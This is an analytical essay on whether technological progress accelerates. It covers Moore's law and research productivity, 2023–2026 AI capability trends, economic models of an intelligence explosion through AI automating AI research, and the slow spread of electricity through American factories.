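In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), the historian Paul Ceruzzi treated the steady growth of chip capacity as evidence for technological determinism. Capacity had grown at nearly the same rate for over forty years, regardless of changes in politics, the economy or the firms that made the chips. If social groups decide how a technology develops, one would expect their disputes and changes of mind to affect that rate. Ceruzzi thought that historians who had given up determinism needed to explain why the rate had stayed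 so steady.

Donald MacKenzie suggested in his book *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a trend like this is a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a chip company believes that its rivals will double their capacity in two years, it has to plan for the same, so it hires engineers and orders equipment to meet that date. The equipment makers hear the same forecast from all their customers and design their machines accordingly. When the date arrives, the industry has roughly doubled its capacity, and everyone trusts the forecast more. From the early 1990s the American industry published formal roadmaps, which set out what each part of the supply chain would have to achieve and by when.

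MacKenzie's account explains why the line was so straight, since people were aiming at it, but not why they succeeded. The backers of supersonic airliners also shared an expectation, but airliners today fly at about the same speed as the jets of the 1960s. A shared expectation can come true only where physics and costs leave room for improvement. Transistors had unusually large room for improvement because for a long time engineers could make them smaller, faster and cheaper at the same time.

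### The effort behind a steady trend

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, measures how many researchers it took to keep Moore's law going. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, doubling the capacity of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

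Ceruzzi's curve seems to rise on its own because it shows only the results. Managers and governments had to keep deciding to put more people to work on the next doubling, and progress would have slowed long ago if they had stopped at 1971 staffing levels. If competition forced those decisions, as Dafoe's theory implies, then progress stayed steady because of competition, not because chips inherently tend to improve.

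Bloom and colleagues found much the same in other fields.

| Field | What they counted as progress | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, from 1971 | Growth in transistors per chip | Fell 6.8 percent a year |
| New drugs, from 1970 | Drugs approved | Fell by a factor of about 5 |
| Cancer, 1975–2006, effort counted in publications | Years of life saved | Fell by a factor of 1.2 |
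| Cancer, 1975–2006, effort counted in clinical trials | Years of life saved | Fell by a factor of 4.8 |
| Whole US economy, from the 1930s | Growth in productivity | Fell by a factor of 41 |

The figure for the whole economy is the most damaging to Kurzweil's argument. He expects each method to run out and a new one to replace it, so he could dismiss declining returns on chips or drugs as a sign that those methods were getting old. But the whole economy includes new methods as they arrive. Research effort in the United States increased about 23-fold after the 1930s, and growth did not speed up. This is hard to reconcile with his assumption that each addition to knowledge is as useful as the last.

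The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds 2,000 if the chip started with 2,000, and two billion if it started with two billion. Measured by transistors added, research has become tens of thousands of times more productive. Economists have a good reason to use percentages, because steady economic growth comes from steady percentage improvements in productivity. But it is true both that chip research is getting much less productive in percentage terms and that each year's new chips improve on the old ones by more transistors than ever before.

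The two cancer figures differ only in how research effort is counted. The patients and the years of life saved are the same in both rows, yet one row suggests a slight decline and the other a steep one.

A technology can still improve exponentially if the number of researchers grows fast enough, even though each researcher achieves less. But the figures are evidence against progress accelerating without a matching increase in effort.

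### How fast AI is improving

The trends in AI are steeper than those in drugs or crops, but they cover only a few years. The best known comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then works out the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a worker for an hour, since most jobs are not made up of neatly defined software tasks.

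In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The doubling time was 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024.

These three numbers look like a doubling time that keeps shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth, but the shorter periods contain fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result affects the estimate more. In March METR also corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, as it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Later estimates by others are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure,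 in which models must succeed 80 percent of the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who forecast AI development, give 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Progress has clearly been faster since about 2023 than before, but it is much less clear that the doubling time is still getting shorter.

METR can no longer answer the question with its current tasks. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To measure longer horizons, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each new task.

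Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the index includes both easy and hard tests, Epoch can use it to compare models that are too far apart in ability for any one test. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It rose 16.5 points in the first 21 months and almost 25 in the next 21. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds that the best score grew about 90 percent faster afterwards, at roughly 15 points a year.

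Since then the pace has hardly changed. Epoch's more recent figure, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. On this index, AI progress sped up once and has been steady since, which isn't what Kurzweil's law would predict.

But Epoch's points have no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not make as much practical difference as one from 130 to 140. Points can also rise steadily while task lengths grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Whether AI is accelerating therefore depends on which scale we use to define steady progress.

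Individual tests have a simpler defect, which is that scores cannot exceed 100 percent. Scores tend to start near zero, rise quickly and level off, even if the ability being tested continues to grow. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet managed, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the test exhausted. The curve will now stay flat whether or not AI gets better at mathematics.

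Scores can also depend on the software through which a model takes the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, the best score was 0.5 percent in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. Either score is an enormous improvement in six months, but comparing 0.5 percent with 99.9 percent would overstate the model's progress, because part of that gain came from the change in software.

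### What the progress costs

A model may succeed on longer tasks partly because its owner lets it run for longer, at greater expense. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued, in a series of essays on AI and computing power, that the cost of reaching the longest time horizons has been rising steeply. If so, METR's curve reflects higher spending as well as better technology, much as Moore's law reflected more researchers as well as better chips.

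Others point out that the price of any given level of performance has fallen sharply. The ARC Prize Foundation estimated that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 percent on the first version of the ARC puzzles in December 2024, at about $200 a task. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on them at 52 cents a task, which is nearly 400 times cheaper.

The two observations are compatible. Last year's abilities get cheaper very quickly, while the newest ones may cost more than the newest did a year earlier. The falling price is what matters to a business that wants to automate a routine task. Ord's question is more important for predicting how long the most advanced models will keep improving at the present rate, because that depends on how long companies can keep increasing their spending.

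Big technology companies have been increasing their capital spending very fast. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' total would be 77 percent higher than the year before. At that rate they would be spending more than $12 trillion a year by 2031, or about two-fifths of everything the United States now produces. Growth will therefore have to slow well before then. Ord expects "appreciable slowing" in AI from 2027.

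A steep trend is good evidence that whatever produced it was working during the years it covers. It is also a fair guide to the next year or so, as long as the money, chips and researchers keep arriving. Over longer periods, differences in the growth rate compound. METR's horizon will grow about 13-fold in two years if it doubles every 196 days, and almost 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Coal output and world population followed the curves described by Adams and von Foerster for much longer than AI has followed any of these trends, and both eventually departed from them.

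Slower growth in spending won't necessarily slow AI progress by the same amount. Engineers may find ways to get more from each chip, as they often have, and AI systems may take over some of the research that has needed more and more people.

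## Can AI research speed itself up without limit?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. Progress would keep accelerating with the same staff and machines, because AI would be doing the research. Progress under Moore's law was also fast, but chip companies kept it up only by adding researchers.

Such a process needs a feedback loop, but a feedback loop does not guarantee it. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without a runaway. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate several ideas that people often confuse:

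- In a feedback loop, what a system produces today goes back into it tomorrow.
- AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
- Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or computing power.
- An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, takes AI's capabilities to infinity in a finite time.

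A company could therefore automate all its research and still see progress slow down if each new improvement were hard enough to find. Most writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Cunningham and colleagues do, to mean any large acceleration that sustains itself.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected such a machine by 2000.

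"Unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine might design a better one while the improvements got smaller and smaller. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the argument easier to examine by dividing it into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
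3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every premise of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He thinks a lack of will or active prevention is the most likely obstacle, so his argument does not show that superintelligence is inevitable.

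He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For the step beyond human intelligence, he points out that people can usually improve a program or a learning method once they have it. Having children also produces human intelligence, but parents cannot refine the method to produce more and more intelligent children. His argument for the last premise is essentially Good's.

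In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He mainly disputes the claim that it would then grow into superintelligence. That claim depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

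If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, AI will be more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. But if the gain starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, all the generations together will add only about 21 percent.

Chalmers agrees that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but replies that small differences in ability seem to make a large difference to what people design. For example, Alan Turing helped create the computer, which an average person would not have done. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The example also compares people's ability to design machines, not their intelligence, and many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but still unable to do what he did.

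Thorstad is right about Turing, but Chalmers has better replies. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, just some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of the same ability. But a machine that keeps getting better at programming might not become equally good at biology, persuasion or war. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly these abilities are connected.

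Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

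The chess example weakens the argument less than it seems to. Each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

Thorstad makes a similar case against Bostrom, who argues that intelligence will grow explosively if a lot of effort goes into improving it and improvements come easily. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom suggests that once programmers had copied a human brain in software, they could quickly find ways to simplify it and make it run faster. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to expect them to continue through many tenfold increases. He considers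 the claim that such growth will be sustained extraordinary, and thinks it needs extraordinary evidence. That standard is reasonable for the claim that machines will surpass us as we surpass mice, but the claim that AI research will speed up for a shorter period needs less support.

His most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and the rest are deeper and more cautious. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't change which ideas are left to find.

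### How the feedback loop works

Harder discoveries slow research down, while better AI speeds it up. A simple model shows which effect wins. Let I be the total amount of research up to now, and let S be the performance of AI software. Suppose that

S = Iʳ

The exponent r stands for the returns to research, which is the number of times performance doubles when total research effort doubles once. Suppose also that hardware stays fixed, that AI does all the research, and that it adds to I at a rate proportional to its performance. Then

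dI/dt = kS = kIʳ

where k is a constant.

For S to double, I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But AI is also twice as good by then, so it does the research twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1 if r is above 1, and more than 1 if r is below 1.

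| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for each doubling, compared with the last | 2.7 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.35 times | The same | 0.85 times |
| Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year | 14.5 years | 1 year | 2.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 53 years | 10 years | 5.4 years |

At r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At r = 1, it improves exponentially. At r = 1.3, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many would fit into about 6.8 times the length of the first. Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then, but it could still hold for several doublings.

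Chalmers quotes a more extreme version, published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AI does the work, each doubling also speeds up the AI, so the first takes two years, the next one year, then six months, then three, and the whole process is over in four years. The argument also requires every doubling to take the same amount of work, however many came before it.

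The model does not need that assumption. Discoveries get harder in every column of the table, including the one with the runaway. So neither the fish pond nor Thorstad's example of computer chips is enough to refute an intelligence explosion. Research effort on chips rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or roughly four doublings, while transistors per chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5. Returns that high would produce a runaway if chips could do all the research on chips and build the factories too. For the American economy as a whole, estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about a third, so whether a runaway occurs depends on the field.

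### Estimates for AI software

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Epoch's best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust this number for a company that has fully automated its AI research and has a fixed supply of chips.

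| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Engineers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

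Their estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they put the chance that software progress would accelerate at first at about 60 percent.

The largest adjustment, from 1.4 to 2.8, determines whether the estimate of r is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling in training efficiency as two doublings of software. They chose 2 because small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Without this step, their other adjustments would bring r down to about 0.6. Some adjustment is justified because better training does make AI more capable, but the answer to the main question depends on its size, for which there is little direct evidence.

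Even at r = 1.2, the acceleration may be weak. In the simple model, each doubling would take 11 percent less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden also account for researchers duplicating each other's work and for limited computing power, and with their middle values for both, the reduction would be only about 3 percent.

Much of the speed in their forecast comes instead from a jump at the beginning. They imagine the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and they estimate that software would then improve about 8 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024. If the pace stayed there, one year would bring eight years of software progress. That would equal four years of overall AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power.

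Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 percent that such a company would achieve more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would achieve more than ten. They assume that software has a ceiling and that r falls to zero as software approaches it. They place the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point, a range they admit involves a fair amount of guesswork. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

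*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, attributes the wide disagreement among experts to flawed data and models in existing estimates. For example, AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from historical records how fast software would have improved if only the number of researchers had grown.

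### Computing power, slow experiments and human tasks

An AI company uses computers to test ideas as well as to train its products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other research. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power.

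This would matter less if the researchers could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, for instance by choosing better tests or running them on smaller models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how far thinking can replace computing power. Their two ways of analysing the data gave conflicting answers. Cunningham's paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

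Davidson and Houlden take a middle position. In one of their calculations, 900 times as much intellectual work makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. If thinking can't replace experiments beyond a certain point, the speedup would be even smaller.

Experiments also take time. If a training run lasts three months, a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still has to wait three months for the result. Eth and Davidson (2025) answer in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. This is possible, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to train a more powerful model, as companies usually have, can't also use it to shorten the run. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which AI gives up some progress to make training faster, and their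 main conclusion still held.

Some work may remain that AI can't do at all. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of a research project 100 times faster, while people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. The project will take

0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109

of the original time, so it will be about nine times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only ten times faster. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that the human share would shrink as companies worked on automating it, but a task may remain because it is especially hard to automate.

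Cunningham and colleagues show how partial automation could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. AI might rapidly improve one part of the training process until another part limited overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its use of the chip.

Better algorithms may also be useful only on larger computers. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe,

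C = min(A, T) × T

where C is AI capability, A the efficiency of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. If T is 10, then raising A from 1 to 10 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips. They do not claim that AI follows this formula exactly. They do accept evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that past improvements in algorithms have favoured large-scale training, which means that a company with fixed hardware could do worse than historical trends suggest.

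All these models also leave out human caution. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal risks. Managers can slow the loop, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed.

### When the whole economy joins the loop

The models so far mostly keep hardware fixed, but more capable AI can earn money that companies can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this hardware loop to their model, drawing on work by Tom Davidson and three economists, and expect it to be slower than the software loop. A company can install a better algorithm in a day, but factories and power stations take years to build. The two loops can still reinforce each other, so AI progress might accelerate even if neither loop was strong enough alone.

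Economists have long studied a similar loop in population growth. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools can produce about twice as much. They will also have more ideas, which everyone can use at no extra cost, so output can more than double. For much of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI could do everything workers do, companies could use their output to build more AI workers, and the loop could start again.

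Tom Davidson examined this possibility in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He thought AI might plausibly cause explosive growth before 2100, meaning that world output would grow by at least 30 percent a year and so double in under three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, later of Mechanize, reached a similar conclusion in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but they thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

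The economist William Nordhaus was more sceptical in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth keeps accelerating only if computing can easily replace labour and other inputs. He checked economic statistics for signs of this, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's tests are a good check on claims that the whole economy has already begun to accelerate. They are less useful as an early warning, because an acceleration could begin inside an AI company before it had much effect on national statistics. They also use data from before the current generation of AI.

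AI might get much better at improving AI but not at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which are useful for AI research, from "broad" abilities, which are useful in the economy. Progress might speed up in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly, but remain slow in messier ones. Chalmers left the same question open about programming and other abilities. But the separation might not last, because an AI very good at research might discover how to make machines learn other skills from much less data.

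### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

AI was doing a large part of the work at the leading companies by 2026, but most of the evidence came from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and systems that May. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a bad idea can take as many lines to implement as a good one.

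Anthropic also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 beat the humans about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since the need for human judgement about what to try next is one of the things that might continue to limit the speed of AI research.

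In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The index also doesn't measure speed, so it would rise as Claude led more projects even if Claude finished them no faster than people would have.

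The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

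Outsiders have been less impressed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research questions. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both projects. Two projects are too few to generalize from, though the result fits the view that AI is currently better at carrying out research than at judging it. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat.

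People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In METR's own 2026 survey of technical workers, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

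### Was the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues used some of these numbers to estimate whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. For that to happen, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

- the returns to research, which they take to be about 1 because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the extra research effort that a company gets when its AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they do not know;
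- the gain in capability from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

The unknown quantity therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

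Cunningham and colleagues assess how close AI companies are by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has since risen fourfold, the average gain per point is about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but was probably getting stronger.

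The fourfold figure is probably too high. If productivity only doubled, the gain was about 4 percent per point. Engineering is only one part of research, so the effect on research as a whole was probably even smaller.

However, two other assumptions could change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms of all kinds improve tenfold each year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be about 19 percent per point. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what AI companies would need to measure and publish.

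Epoch's index offers a rough check on the result. It has risen steadily since 2024 and did not clearly speed up in 2026, although AI took on much more of the research that year. Computing power and staff were growing too, so AI's contribution could not have been large enough to change the trend visibly. But a weak effect would be hard to detect. If software accounts for half of AI progress, making software research 50 percent faster would speed up overall progress by only 25 percent, from 15 points a year to about 19.

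Forecasters disagree about what will happen next. In a METR study in August 2025, AI experts gave a median probability of 20 percent that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. His forecast is about a different event, since an AI could build its successor without working faster than people. In September, the Exame article *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months.

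### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, a leading company develops an AI that matches its best programmers in March 2027. AI then takes over more and more of the research and becomes vastly better at it than any human by the end of the year.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the forecast behind the scenario compresses about six years of AI progress into eight months. That is faster than their own central estimate, but they see a roughly 20 percent chance of an even faster intelligence explosion. Erdil and his Mechanize colleague Matthew Barnett consider full automation inevitable, but they doubt that better software alone could improve AI algorithms by more than about a factor of ten before the gains ran out.

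It is too early to judge the central forecast, because its most important dates are still in the future. It predicted that, as an earlier step, AI assistants would make a leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026. The surveys of individual productivity are consistent with this but do not confirm it, since a programmer who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments. Epoch's index cannot show whether the speedup happened either, because an effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models.

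The scenario was right that companies would use AI extensively in their own research by 2026. But this was easier to predict than a runaway, and it would have happened even if r were below 1. The forecast of a runaway will face a much harder test once AI can do nearly all of the research. If progress then slows while the chip supply stays the same, the returns were too low to sustain a runaway.

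## How fast do inventions come into use?

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works. Most other organisations take longer. A hospital, for example, has to buy a product based on the model, check that it is safe, train its staff and change how they work. AI could therefore improve very quickly for years before it changed most people's jobs.

An invention is a new idea or method, and innovation is its first practical use, often as a product. Diffusion is the invention's spread into ordinary use. Test scores and time horizons measure what AI companies have invented. Nobody can tell from them how soon hospitals or banks will use those inventions.

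### What invention dates leave out

In *The Shock of the Old* (2008), the historian David Edgerton points out that people typically use a technology most several decades after its invention. He complains that most histories of technology are about invention and early use, and the usual timelines give 1903 for flight and 1945 for nuclear power. Steam power is associated with the early industrial revolution, but it was more important in 1900 than in 1800, even relative to other sources of power. In 1941 a farmer in Washington State was still harvesting wheat with a combine pulled by twenty mules, although tractors had been replacing animals in some areas for 25 years.

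Timelines also leave out failures, and most inventions never come into use. People also tend to compare a new technology with having nothing, when they should compare it with the best alternative. The economist Robert Fogel compared American railways with canals and horse-drawn wagons, and calculated that railways added less than 5 percent to the country's output in 1890. Without them, the economy would have reached the same output a year or two later.

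Even invention itself can look faster than it was. In the 1960s, pilots flew the X-15 at almost seven times the speed of sound. In 2004, NASA's X-43A flew only slightly faster, for ten seconds, after being carried into the air by one of the same bombers that had carried the X-15. A newspaper nevertheless described the 2004 flight as the result of a century's steady advance.

Edgerton's examples are a good reason not to assume that a technology's effects begin when it is invented, but they don't show that the effects will be small. Electricity and cars have been spreading for more than a century, and Edgerton accepts that a world without electricity is much harder to imagine than one without aeroplanes.

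### Electricity in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this delay to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity.

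In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. All the shafts turned all day, even if workers were using only a few machines. If a shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the whole factory.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and the work went on much as before. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

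In the 1890s some manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then shut down one department while the others ran. The change typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was at most about 3 percent of the cost of making goods, so it lowered that cost by less than 1 percent.

Manufacturers gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. Without shafts overhead, they could arrange the machines in the order the work was done, run cranes above them and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, reported that factories often got 20 or 30 percent more output from the same machines, workers and floor space. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

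So engineers knew the main advantage by 1901, but most factories took another two decades or more to benefit from it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give several reasons. The old factories still worked, and it didn't pay to replace them. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, as large regional power companies grew and escaped regulation by town governments. In the 1920s companies were investing heavily in new plants, which they could design for electricity from the start. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended and wages had risen sharply, so managers had more reason to use workers efficiently.

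For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 percent a year, and productivity grew faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 groups of industries. But in 1962 a shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn overhead shafts.

This history shows that a better technology can remain underused long after experts understand its advantages, but not that every important technology needs forty years. David and Wright say that electricity alone can't explain the surge of the 1920s, which might have come sooner with cheaper power or an earlier rise in wages.

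*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison between computers and electric motors against some economists who doubted that the two are much alike. American productivity growth did speed up in the second half of the 1990s, decades after companies bought their first computers, but it slowed again about ten years later. The delay was similar to the one for electric motors, but the boom that followed was much shorter.

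### How long countries take

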